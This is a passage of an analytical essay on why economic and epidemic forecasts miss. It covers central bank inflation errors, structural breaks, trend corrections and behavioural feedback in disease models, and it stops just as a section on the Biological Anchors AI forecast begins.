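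The Bank of England made the same kinds of error in forecasting output. In November 2022 it forecast a mild but long recession, which did not happen, partly because gas prices fell and the government capped household energy bills. But the Bank also found that it had overestimated how much a given rise in energy prices reduces activity, partly because households and firms were more willing and able to use less energy. It had therefore misjudged both the path of energy prices and the size of their effect. The International Monetary Fund also expected a British recession in 2023 but dropped the forecast that year, as The Independent's *Bank of England admits it made errors in inflation forecasts* reported.

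The same November forecast put inflation at almost exactly zero for the end of 2025. Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* gives the figure as 0.02% if the Bank's interest rate followed market expectations and reached 5.25% by mid-2023, or 0.84% if the rate stayed at 3%. Inflation came nowhere near zero, and the path of interest rates doesn't excuse the miss, because the Bank did raise the rate to 5.25%, in August 2023. In February 2026 the Bank was still forecasting that inflation would fall by more than a percentage point, to 2.0%.

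The Bank of England's August 2023 forecast first overestimated inflation and then underestimated it. The *Monetary Policy Report* (2023) projected that inflation would return to the 2% target by early 2025, but it did so in May 2024. The same forecast put inflation at 1.5% for the end of 2025, according to a table in a briefing from the CBI (2023), a British employers' organisation, and that was much too low. Whether the forecast seemed too pessimistic or too optimistic therefore depended on when it was checked.

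According to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), another energy shock made the February 2026 forecast of 2.0% out of date within weeks, when a conflict in the Middle East raised the price of crude oil and therefore of fuel.

### How much of this was avoidable?

Other forecasters did no better. Bernanke compared seven central banks and found that all of them became much less accurate. The table shows the typical error of their inflation forecasts one year ahead, in percentage points. The measure is the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses. The table omits the seventh bank, the US Federal Reserve, because it publishes its forecasts on a different timetable.

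| Central bank | 2015–19 | Spring 2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| United Kingdom | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Euro area | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |

The Bank of England ranked fourth of six central banks for forecast accuracy. Sweden's central bank had the best record before the pandemic and the worst during the surge, while Norway's went from worst to second best, so accuracy in quiet years did not predict accuracy in the crisis. The ranking is also a poor measure of skill, because the countries faced different shocks. For example, high gas prices hurt Britain and the euro area more than the United States.

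Private forecasters made almost the same errors about British inflation as the Bank of England. During the surge, their average forecast had a typical error of 4.67 percentage points, compared with the Bank's 4.60, and the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.97. Even after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, NIESR, an independent British institute, forecast in *Consumers forced to tighten their belts further* (2022) that inflation would peak above 8% in the third quarter of 2022.

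Bernanke concludes that global shocks were the main cause and that unusually large errors were probably inevitable. The comparison supports him only in part. Similar errors by everybody may mean that the event was unforeseeable, but forecasters who shared the same models and assumptions would also make similar errors. Bernanke accepts this, and says that any weakness in method was common to central banks. The reruns are better evidence, and they suggest that his defence is strong for the peak of inflation but weak for the years after it.

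The invasion of Ukraine only partly excuses even the Bank's error about the peak. Nobody could reasonably have put the invasion into a forecast in August 2021. But before it happened, the Bank had already raised its expected peak from 4% to 7¼%, nearly half of the way to the actual peak of 11.1%, because energy and goods prices were rising much faster than it had assumed. In the Bank's defence, it took its energy price assumptions from financial markets, where traders with money at stake hadn't foreseen the rise either.

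Kanngiesser and Willems, who are on the Bank's staff, defend its longer record, finding that its inflation forecasts since 2011 have been unbiased, meaning not systematically too high or too low. They measure this by the median error, which is the middle one when all the errors are ranked. Nine errors of zero and one of 8 points have a median of zero and a mean of 0.8. The median is a sensible way to check for bias in ordinary years, but the large errors of 2021–23 barely affect it. Using the mean, the Bank of England finds that its forecasts for two years ahead were 1.6 points too low between 2015 and 2025, and that all of this bias comes from the period after the pandemic. From 2015 to 2019 the bias was only 0.1 points. The mean is probably the more relevant measure for households, who had to pay the higher prices.

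The Bank's measured accuracy also depends on the choice of average. By the median, a no-change forecast, which assumes that inflation will stay where it is, had errors about 1.5 times as large as the Bank's one year ahead and 2.3 times as large two years ahead. The Bank's advantage was smaller when it used root mean squared error to compare itself with a simple statistical model that predicts inflation only from its own recent values. The model's errors were about 20% larger than the Bank's one year ahead and the same size two and three years ahead. The Bank's knowledge of energy, wages and supply chains had improved its forecasts for about a year ahead but added nothing measurable beyond that. Hendry and Muellbauer go further and argue that the Bank's type of model is unsound when the economy shifts, and that better statistical methods could have reduced the Bank's errors.

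## Can a model with the right causes forecast worse than a bare trend?

The Bank of England's August 2021 forecast failed partly because gas prices rose far more than financial markets had expected. But a causal model can fail even with the right values for its drivers, which should make it much more accurate. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983), the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff gave exchange rate models the values that the drivers later took, and the models did no better than a no-change forecast.

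### Exchange rates

Meese and Rogoff tested three leading models of the period. All three explained the exchange rate between two currencies by differences in the two countries' money supply, national income and interest rates. One added expected inflation, and another added both expected inflation and trade balances. They estimated the models on monthly data that began in March 1973. Starting in November 1976, they forecast up to twelve months ahead, then moved the data window forward by a month and estimated the models again, repeating this until mid-1981.

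The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of the twelve-month forecasts, in percent.

| Dollar against | No-change forecast | The three causal models |
|---|---|---|
| German mark | 13 | 16 to 19 |
| Japanese yen | 18 | 19 to 20 |
| British pound | 10 | 14 to 15 |

The test rules out errors in the driver path, but not errors in the effect sizes. In a companion paper the same year, Meese and Rogoff replaced their estimated effect sizes with a range of values from theory and other studies. The models still failed to beat the no-change forecast up to a year ahead, although some did better over longer periods.

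Later work has weakened this result but not overturned it. Cheung, Chinn and Garcia Pascual (2005), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Nineties*, tested newer models and found none that consistently beat the no-change forecast across currencies and horizons. Rossi (2013), in the survey *Exchange Rate Predictability*, found that models based on how central banks set interest rates, or on countries' foreign assets, had some success. But their success depended on the period, the horizon and the test, and the no-change forecast was the hardest benchmark to beat.

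Engel and West (2005), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, offer an explanation for how a model with the right causes can lose to a no-change forecast. Traders set today's exchange rate according to what they expect its drivers to do over many years. If they give distant years nearly as much weight as the present, the rate moves almost at random even when the causal model is true, because it changes mainly when expectations change. Losing to a no-change forecast is therefore weak evidence against a model's causes.

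### A shift in the mean

That explanation applies only to things that people buy and sell based on their expectations. Causal models also forecast national output and productivity less accurately than simple rules do, even though these have no market price that already reflects the news. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, explain these failures with a theory that assumes the economy shifts unexpectedly, the data are limited and inaccurate, and the forecaster's model is wrong in unknown ways.

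Under these assumptions, the most damaging event for a forecast is a shift in the mean of the series. Suppose a series closes half of the gap to its mean each period. The mean has long been 2, and a forecaster has fitted a model that describes the series perfectly:

next value = ½ × 2 + ½ × last value

Now the mean moves to 6, and nothing else changes. The series starts at 2 and climbs.

| Period | Actual value | Fitted model's forecast | Miss | No-change forecast | Miss |
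|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 5.75 | 3.75 | 2 | 5.5 | 0.25 |

The fitted model misses by 2 every period, always in the same direction. The actual value is ½ × 6 plus half the last value, and the forecast is ½ × 2 plus half the last value. When one is subtracted from the other, the last value cancels and leaves ½ × (6 − 2) = 2. In general,

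miss = (1 − *r*) × (new mean − old mean)

where *r* is the share of the gap that remains after one period. New data don't reduce this miss, because the model keeps pulling its forecast back towards a mean that no longer exists. The no-change forecast contains no theory at all, but its starting point moves with the series, so its error halves each period.

Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, used artificial data to test which mistakes harm forecasts. Their series depended on its own last value and on a driver. Leaving the driver out of the model made the forecasts less precise, but the outcomes stayed within the expected range. Halving the effect of the last value, from 0.8 to 0.4, did little harm when the mean of the series was zero before and after. The same change ruined the forecasts when it moved the mean from 50 to 17, even though the model had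 been correct until then and was given the driver's true future values. In another run they halved the effect again, raised the constant from 10 to 50 and left the driver out of the model. The two changes to the series offset each other, so its mean stayed at 100, and the forecasts held up although almost everything in the model was wrong.

This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which modest errors about drivers compounded into huge ones. For a quantity that grows, the mean that matters is the average growth rate, so a forecaster who misjudges that rate has the wrong mean.

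### Relevant and irrelevant variables

Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, shows that causally relevant variables always give the best forecasts if a model matches the economy exactly and changes whenever the economy does. If the model is a simplification but the economy doesn't shift, these variables still generally help. If the model is a simplification and the economy shifts, nobody can prove that they forecast better than causally irrelevant variables.

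In Hendry's counterexample, national output depends on the exchange rate until some date and on a different variable after it. A forecaster who doesn't know about the switch fits a model with both variables to the whole record. If the record has 40 periods before the switch and 10 after it, Hendry's formula implies that the model gives the exchange rate 64% of its old effect, although its true effect is now zero. The new cause gets only 36% of its true effect. The model includes the right cause, but its forecasts still wrongly respond to every change in the exchange rate.

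The no-change forecast of output is right on average after the switch because last period's output already reflects whichever cause is at work, even though it doesn't cause this period's output. The forecast is imprecise, and it beats the causal model here only because it has no lasting bias. Hendry built the example to show that this can happen, and it doesn't show how often.

### Why fitted relations shift

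In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas gave economists a reason to expect such shifts. People act on what they expect, and their expectations depend on government policy. A relation fitted to data from one policy can therefore change when the government adopts another.

The standard illustration is the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. While people expect 2%, the data follow this line:

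unemployment = 6 − ½ × inflation

A government that treats the line as fixed might raise inflation to 6% and expect unemployment of 3%. But once people expect inflation of 6%, unemployment returns to 5%, and the line becomes 8 − ½ × inflation. Each point of unexpected inflation still lowers unemployment by half a point, but the constant has moved from 6 to 8, the kind of shift that Clements and Hendry describe.

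Relations also shift for reasons unrelated to expectations. In 2020 the British government's furlough scheme paid much of the wages of people who could not work. As an Economics Observatory article points out, unemployment and wages therefore responded little to the collapse in output, and their usual relations broke down.

Clements and Hendry describe an earlier British case, in which a model of the demand for money had fitted the data well for almost a decade. A legislative change in 1984 led banks to pay interest on current accounts, which made people more willing to keep money in them. The model forecast a series of falls during the fastest rise on record, and almost all the outcomes lay outside its 95% ranges. It had left out the interest rate on current accounts, which had been zero until then, so no test on the earlier data could have shown that the rate mattered.

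### Correcting a model without knowing what broke

A forecaster can correct such a model's forecasts before finding out what has shifted. One method, which economists call an intercept correction, adds the model's last miss to its next forecast. In the table above, the fitted model's forecast for period 2 is 3. Adding the miss of 2 from period 1 gives 5, which is right, and the corrected forecasts for periods 3 and 4 are right too. The correction does nothing for period 1, because the mean had not yet moved when the forecaster made that forecast.

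The correction makes forecasts worse when nothing has shifted, because the last miss is then only last period's random shock, which the correction carries into the next forecast. In a model like this one, that doubles the average squared error, so the typical error rises by about 41%. In Hendry and Mizon's artificial data, a similar correction raised the typical error less, from 0.87 to 1.0. After a shift, it reduced the typical error over the next nine forecasts from 3.8 to 2.0.

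The same trade-off appears in real data. Hendry and Mizon forecast British national output from the start of 2008 with a simple model and with a robust version that corrected itself using the latest change in output. The robust version halved the typical error over the first five quarters of the financial crisis. Clements and Hendry found more mixed results when they tested a model from Norway's central bank. Over a single twelve-quarter period, the bank's model forecast best and a rule based only on recent changes did worst. When they split the period into three and made new forecasts at the start of each part, the rule based on recent changes did best, because it had more chances to start just after a shift and less time for its random errors to grow.

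### British productivity

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the UK government's official economic forecasts, has repeated the error in the table for more than a decade. British productivity, or output per hour worked, grew more slowly after the 2008 financial crisis. *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2026) finds that the OBR's forecasts since 2010 were persistently too high, as if it expected growth to return to its old rate. The OBR uses a large model that the Treasury built in the 1970s, and officials adjust the results by judgement.

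Castle and her co-authors compared the OBR's forecasts with a method that sets expected growth by averaging over the previous two years, using only the data available when the OBR made each forecast. Before the pandemic, their method was substantially more accurate for forecasts more than about five quarters ahead. With data up to 2025, the two perform similarly up to about ten quarters ahead, and the simpler method is more accurate by a growing margin after that. The longer range matters most for policy because, according to Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) in *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors*, a Chancellor's room for spending or tax cuts depends on forecasts three to five years ahead.

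The comparison is good evidence that the OBR adapted too slowly, but it may overstate how much better a forecaster could have done. Martinez, Castle and Hendry published the method in 2022, when everyone knew that productivity growth had stayed low. If growth had recovered in 2012, a two-year average would have been too low for a while and the OBR's forecasts would have looked good. In Hendry and Mizon's artificial data, the old model did recover when the series returned to its former behaviour. Forecasters in 2010 could not know whether productivity growth would recover, but by 2016 they had much less excuse for assuming it would.

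### Would trend corrections have caught the inflation of 2021–24?

The strongest claim for these methods comes from Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026). They argue in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24* that the Bank reacted too slowly to the surge in inflation, and that forecasters who detected changes in trend quickly could have made substantially better forecasts.

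Their method uses no information about energy, wages or interest rates. It fits a trend line to the monthly price level and forecasts the next month. After a large miss, the forecaster corrects for it as though it were a one-off. If the next month brings another miss in the same direction, the forecaster looks for a new trend that would explain both, either a straight line or a curve that gradually flattens. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024*, go through the period in this way:

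| Months that revealed a break | Corrected forecast runs to | Typical error in the price level |
|---|---|---|
| April and May 2021 | September 2021 | 0.15% |
| October and November 2021 | March 2022 | 0.40% |
| April and May 2022 | September 2023 | 0.47% |
| October 2023 | March 2024 | small |

The third forecast is impressive because it covers 17 months, including the peak of inflation and much of its fall. But each new forecast in the table came after the previous one had failed. In a statement published by INET Oxford, an economics institute, Castle describes the forecasts as very accurate except immediately after each shift. That is a large exception, because the twelve-month-ahead forecasts that she and her co-authors also made were poor after the first two breaks, even with the corrected trends. A forecaster who used the method in the summer of 2021 would therefore have missed most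 of the surge, as the Bank did. By the spring of 2022, when the long, accurate forecast was made, the Bank already expected inflation to exceed 10%.

Hindsight also helped the researchers. They used the misses in both months to choose the shape of the new trend, but most of the longer forecasts started from the first month. The forecast dated April 2022 therefore relies partly on the May price figure, which came out in June. A two-month delay is still short, but the dates in the table make the method look quicker than it would have been. The flattening curve also had falling inflation built into it. Part of the fall is arithmetic, as the 2025 paper acknowledges, because annual inflation drops when large price rises from a year earlier leave the comparison.

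The method can also mistake noise for a break. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, warn that if a large miss comes from a one-off event or a measurement error, fitting a new trend could make the next forecasts worse, so they usually wait for two misses. In their simulations, the method detected a change in the monthly trend at least four times the size of the typical random shock more than 90% of the time after one month. A change half as large took two months, and smaller ones took longer.

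The Bank's inflation forecasts one year ahead were more accurate than those of a simple statistical model, so the inflation record does not show that bare trends generally beat the Bank. The case for trend corrections is strongest just after a break, and a central bank could use them alongside its causal model.

### "What if" questions

A trend forecast can be accurate and still be useless for making a decision. The 17-month inflation forecast began before most of the Bank's interest-rate rises and turned out roughly right. Castle and her co-authors suggest that interest rates may have little effect on inflation, that global energy prices may have driven the surge and its end, or that the rate rises may have slowed inflation and the trend happened to match the result. The forecast is equally consistent with all three explanations, so the Bank can't use it to decide whether to raise rates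 next time.

Forecasters can use a causal model to answer that kind of question even when its forecasts are wrong. In the earlier example, the fitted model forecasts 3 for period 2, and the actual value is 5. If a tax cut would add 1, the model forecasts 4 with the cut, and the actual value would be 6. Both forecasts miss by 2, but the difference between them correctly gives the effect of the tax cut because the error in the mean cancels out. The no-change forecast is 4 with or without the cut, so it misses by 1 without the cut and by 2 with it. It is at least as accurate as the model in both cases, but it contains no estimate of what the cut would do.

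Clements and Hendry therefore advise against choosing a model for policy by its forecasting record, since a model can forecast badly and still be right about the effects of policy. This holds only if the policy doesn't itself cause the shift, as Lucas warned it could. In his example, the fitted line also got the effect of policy wrong. It predicted that higher inflation would cut unemployment from 5% to 3%, but the lasting effect was zero.

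## Why did epidemic models miss when the mechanism was understood?

Lucas warned that people adjust to the policies economists study. They adjust to epidemics too, seeing fewer friends when hospitals fill up and more when the news improves. Epidemiologists understand how an infection spreads from person to person much better than economists understand how prices affect wages. Even so, one of the best-known epidemic forecasts was too high by a factor of about 20, largely because people changed their behaviour.

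### The threshold at R = 1

The standard model of an epidemic, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927, divides a population of *N* people into three groups. Susceptible people (*S*) can catch the disease, infected people (*I*) can pass it on, and recovered people are immune. Each day some susceptible people become infected and some infected people recover:

new infections per day = c × p × I × S/N

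recoveries per day = γ × I

Here *c* is the number of contacts a person has in a day, *p* is the chance that a contact between an infected and a susceptible person passes on the disease, and *γ* (gamma) is the share of infected people who recover in a day. Dividing new infections by recoveries gives the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects:

R = (c × p ÷ γ) × S/N

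Cases grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. Suppose people stay infected for five days on average, and each contact has a 2% chance of passing on the disease. While nearly everyone is susceptible, ten contacts a day give an R of 1, eleven give 1.1 and nine give 0.9. Over 20 five-day generations of infection, or about three months, an R of 1.1 multiplies cases 6.7-fold and an R of 0.9 cuts them to about an eighth. A forecaster who expects a steady 1,000 cases a day but misjudges contacts by a tenth could see 6,700 or 120 after three months. The same mistake at an R of 3 would also compound, but the forecaster would be right that cases were rising.

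In the standard model, *c* and *p* stay constant, so only a shortage of susceptible people can end the epidemic. If R starts at 2, cases rise until half the population has caught the disease.

### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) forecast that, if nothing changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for under-reporting (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*). By November 2015 the West African epidemic had reached just over 28,000 reported cases, including those in Guinea (Chretien, Riley and George, 2015, *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*).

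The forecast of 550,000 reported cases was about 20 times the 28,000 reported. This ratio understates the error, because the 28,000 covers an extra country and almost ten more months. Many comparisons use the 1.4 million instead, but that figure includes unreported cases, so it isn't comparable with the 28,000.

The CDC's model was the standard one with an added stage for people who are infected but not yet infectious. The modellers fitted it to cases reported up to late August, and its forecasts for the next two weeks were close, 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone. The January figure depended on the same growth continuing for almost five months. Going from the 8,000 cases forecast for 30 September to 550,000 takes 6.1 doublings, or one every 18 days. If the doubling time had lengthened to 30 days from October, the same calculation would have given about 106,000.

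The correction for unreported cases was also uncertain. The modellers compared the hospital beds their model implied for 28 August with experts' estimates of the beds in use, and concluded that true cases were 2.5 times the reported number. By January 2015 the CDC had cut this factor to 2.0 for Sierra Leone and 1.5 for Liberia (CDC, *Questions and Answers*, 2015). The same document attributes the improved outlook largely to more patients in hospital, community care centres, effective isolation at home and safer burials.

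Other forecasters made the same mistake. Chretien and colleagues found 22 published models that assumed no change in the response to the epidemic, and 18 of them forecast too many cases. The percentage error grew by 29% with each extra week forecast. Models that limited growth, for instance by making transmission decay over time, had errors 90% smaller. The number of parameters in a model made no significant difference. A modeller could therefore do much better by assuming that growth would slow, without knowing exactly why. Intercept corrections similarly help economic forecasts before anyone has found the structural break.

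### What feedback does to the curve

Growth slows partly because people respond to the disease. Researchers knew this before the Ebola epidemic. *Towards a Characterization of Behavior-Disease Models*, published in 2011, described such reactions as a limitation of most models then in use. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, add the response to the standard model by letting transmission fall as deaths rise:

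transmission rate = starting rate × e<sup>−ζ × deaths per day</sup>

The number ζ (zeta) measures how strongly people react to deaths. At ζ = 0 they ignore them, and the model is the standard one. At ζ = 0.05, 10 deaths a day cut transmission by 39%, and 50 deaths a day cut it by 92%.

Caution has a large effect on the epidemic curve. In a city of a million people where R starts at 2 and one in every thousand infected people dies each day, cases stop growing when R falls to 1. If caution alone has to halve transmission, deaths peak at (ln 2)/ζ a day, where ζ measures how strongly people reduce transmission in response to daily deaths. Immunity also lowers R, so the true peak is somewhat lower.

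| Strength of response (ζ) | R when one person dies per day | Deaths per day at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 153 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | at most 69 |
| 0.025 | 1.95 | at most 28 |
| 0.05 | 1.90 | at most 14 |

The peak differs more than tenfold between the top and bottom rows, but early in the epidemic R differs by only 5%, too little to detect in patchy data. A forecaster who fits the first few weeks perfectly still can't tell which row applies.

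Feedback also changes the shape of the curve. As deaths fall, people relax and transmission recovers, so the decline is slow and R stays close to 1. There, a small error in estimating contacts can switch the forecast between decline and growth. Deaths also lag infections by weeks, so people react late and relax late, which can produce repeated waves.

Pant and colleagues fitted models with and without feedback to Covid-19 deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia between March and July 2020. The main feedback model fitted better in all but Iowa and New York. It also gave a higher starting R everywhere, typically by about 1.3, and a smaller total number of infections, typically by 3% of the population. In a model with constant contacts, deaths fall only as the number of susceptible people shrinks, so fitting the decline requires more infections. Such a model also uses one transmission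 rate for the whole wave, which averages the first weeks with later ones when people were more cautious, so its estimate of the starting R is too low. The same biases appeared in artificial data with a known R. The study left out 31 places, mostly because they had too few deaths or no clear rise and fall, so the results may not hold for messier epidemics.

Even with data from a whole wave, it is hard to estimate how strongly people respond to an epidemic, because cases can fall when people become immune or when they become more careful, and case counts alone don't distinguish the two. The response can also change during an epidemic. Keeling, Dyson and colleagues (2022) found in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* that people in England reacted quickly when the government imposed restrictions but much more slowly when it lifted them.

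Some modellers avoid estimating how people respond to an epidemic by using data on people's behaviour, such as records of their movements, as an input. This works for explaining the past, but to forecast, they would also have to predict the movements, which would replace error in the estimated response with error in the predicted path of the driver.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

People can also react to the forecast itself. Suppose a city will have 100,000 cases if nobody publishes a forecast, and every ten cases in a published forecast frighten people into preventing six:

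outcome = 100,000 − 0.6 × published forecast

Suppose an epidemic would cause 100,000 cases if no forecast were published, and people prevent six cases for every ten forecast. If the health agency publishes a forecast of 100,000, only 40,000 cases occur, and the forecast looks 2.5 times too high. The only forecast that would come true is 62,500, and the agency can find it only if it knows how strongly people respond. If people actually prevent three cases for every ten forecast, publishing 62,500 leads to 81,250 cases.

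The accurate forecast also leads to 22,500 more cases in the city than the inaccurate one, so an agency that wants to save lives has a reason to publish the higher forecast. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, added this feedback to the standard model by letting contacts respond to forecasts, and found that a faster response lowered the peak considerably.

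The CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) called its Ebola estimates "a warning and a call to action". Aid then grew quickly, and by March 2015 ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion, nearly half of it from the United States, as Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*.

### England's reopening, July 2021

On 19 July 2021, England lifted almost all legal limits on social contact while the UK was recording around 50,000 Covid-19 cases a day. SPI-M-O, the group of modellers that advised the government, estimated in its *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021) that R in England was between 1.2 and 1.5 and growth was between 3% and 7% a day. At those rates, cases would reach 100,000 a day in 10 to 23 days. The BMJ reported that the health secretary, Sajid Javid, had told Parliament this could happen later in the summer.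 The day before the reopening, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told the BBC that reaching 100,000 was "almost certain" and that the real question was whether cases would reach double that number.

UK cases fell instead, from 54,674 on 17 July to 22,287 on 2 August (The New Daily, 2021). Daily counts are noisy, but reporting quirks don't explain a change of direction this large.

In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts from 90 participants in a public tournament, including 21 self-described experts, with a combination of computer models. Every approach overshot the July peak and forecast far too many cases for the three weeks after it. Experts forecast cases only slightly better than the other participants.

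Football probably caused much of the July surge in transmission. The European Championship ran from June until 11 July, when England lost the final, and people crowded into pubs and homes to watch. In *Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England*, modellers who advised the government acknowledged that they and other groups had misread the surge as a late effect of the May reopening step. They later concluded that the likely cause was a temporary rise in contacts, especially among young men. They had mistaken a temporary change in a driver of transmission for a permanent one.

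Scotland offers a rough check. Its team played its last match on 22 June, and The Conversation reported that its cases began to fall about ten days later, well before England's. (Scottish schools also close in late June, so football may not deserve all the credit.)

A second influence was the "pingdemic", a surge of alerts from the contact-tracing app that told people to isolate. More cases led to more alerts, which led to fewer contacts, an almost automatic feedback. The strength of this feedback depended on a software setting. Keeling and colleagues report that alerts subsided when the app began looking back two days instead of five for contacts of people without symptoms. NIESR's *After the Euros Spike, Herd Immunity May be in Sight* gave more weight to immunity from vaccines and past infection. Months later Graham Medley, an epidemiologist who advised the government, said that modellers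 did "not have a good explanation" for the fall, according to the Jersey Evening Post.

The modellers' projections for hospitals were more accurate than the public forecasts of cases. Keeling and colleagues, who ran the University of Warwick's model, compared its six rounds of 2021 projections with what happened and found that admissions up to September generally stayed within the 95% ranges. Some of this success came from errors that cancelled out. The first round, in February, underestimated both the protection from vaccines and people's caution after reopening, which pushed the projections up. It also overestimated the speed of vaccination and left out the Delta variant, which wasn't yet dominant, and this pushed them down.

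The projected ranges were also very wide. In the July round, the projected peak was about 500 to 950 admissions a day if people took seven months to return to their old habits, and about 1,300 to 4,800 if they took one month. Small errors in assumed vaccine effectiveness mattered nearly as much. A vaccine that prevents 94% of hospital admissions leaves three times as many vaccinated people in hospital as one that prevents 98%, because it fails to prevent 6% of admissions rather than 2%.

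### The US Forecast Hub

Three or four famous misses can't show how accurate epidemic forecasts usually are. The best systematic evidence comes from the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week and stored them before the outcomes were known. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models on weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Each forecast was a set of ranges, and the score penalised ranges that were too wide as well as ranges that missed the actual number of deaths.

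The combined forecast, which merged all eligible models each week, had 39% less error than a no-change forecast and was the only one to beat it in every location. Of the other 26 models, 17 beat the no-change forecast overall. The two best single models came close to the combined forecast, with 37% and 36% less error, but nobody knew in April 2020 which models those would be.

Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, the error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times the error at one week, mostly because the teams didn't allow enough for new surges.

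Over the first four weeks, however, the models improved relative to the no-change forecast, with 11 beating it one week ahead and 19 four weeks ahead. This is probably because deaths follow infections by several weeks, so a team that tracked cases already had information about next month's deaths. Cases are harder to forecast because they have no equally reliable early indicator. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts and found that, while cases were growing in three of the big waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% ranges.

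The models tended to forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Feedback can explain some of this, since frightened people help to end a wave, then help to start the next one when they relax. Only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change. But any forecast that adjusts slowly will show the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove that missing feedback was the cause.

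### Has epidemic forecasting failed?

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner argue in "Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed" that the forecasts failed for reasons including poor data, wrong assumptions, estimates that are too sensitive to small changes, group-think and selective reporting (quoted in *The system-wide effects of dispatch, response and operational performance*). Modellers usually reply that the most alarming figures were conditional forecasts of what would happen if nobody acted. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* makes this reply to similar criticism from Vikram Patel, a Harvard professor, and adds that a dire prediction can change behaviour and so reduce cases.

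For Ebola, the modellers are right that the CDC's report stated its conditions alongside the figure of 550,000. The report also included a scenario in which the epidemic almost ended by 20 January because about 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise isolated by late December, and it warned that each 30 days of delay would roughly triple the number of daily cases at the peak. But the headline figure depended on nobody changing how they nursed the sick or buried the dead while hundreds of thousands of people fell ill. That was never likely, and the report called the higher projections "very unlikely" once the planned measures were in place. Meltzer and colleagues also published a projection for almost five months, despite suggesting that a limit of about three might be more appropriate.

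It is unclear how much the warning itself achieved. The CDC's later review credits the forecast "and other factors", including a United Nations assessment, with prompting the increase in aid. It also cites an estimate that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented 9,097 cases between 23 September and 31 October 2014. Any such estimate depends on a model of how many cases there would have been without these measures, and the models of the time usually overstated that number. The forecast probably saved lives, but nobody observed what would have happened without the extra aid, so that outcome can't be used to defend the forecast's accuracy.

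For July 2021, the reply holds for the official documents but not for the public statements. SPI-M-O wrote that nobody could predict the peak's timing until it had passed, and that its central scenarios assumed people would not react to rising infections. Ferguson's "almost certain" and the tournament forecasts carried no such condition, so they were wrong. There is also little sign that the warnings caused the fall in cases. The end of the football and the app's alerts explain it better, and the alerts responded to cases, not to forecasts.

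This defence is weakest for the Forecast Hub, which asked for unconditional forecasts. Most teams still built in assumptions about policy and behaviour, and the scores rightly count the failure of those assumptions as error. The critics are right about the Hub's case forecasts but wrong about its death forecasts. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two-thirds of the case models failed to beat a forecast of no change. The Hub's combined forecast of deaths was useful for about a month ahead, which is long enough to move staff and equipment between hospitals.

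The most recent research agrees with the critics on one point, that assuming constant behaviour was wrong and biased the results in a predictable direction. *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections*, from August 2026, argues that Covid-19 exposed the limits of fixed transmission rates. Pant and colleagues prove that, for the same starting R, their model without feedback never gives a smaller epidemic than the version with it. They cite earlier studies in which models with feedback also did better on data not used for fitting. Their own comparison, however, covers waves that had already ended, so they could use 123 days of deaths to estimate how strongly people had reacted. Someone forecasting a new epidemic in its third week would have to guess how strongly people would react.

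## What went wrong in the Biological Anchors forecast of AI?

Biological Anchors, the best-known forecast of advanced AI, missed because it set two growth rates too low. This was a simpler problem than the one with epidemic models, which missed largely because people reacted to the disease. Ajeya Cotra, who made the forecast while a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, had said openly that one of the two rates was a weak guess.

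### How the forecast worked

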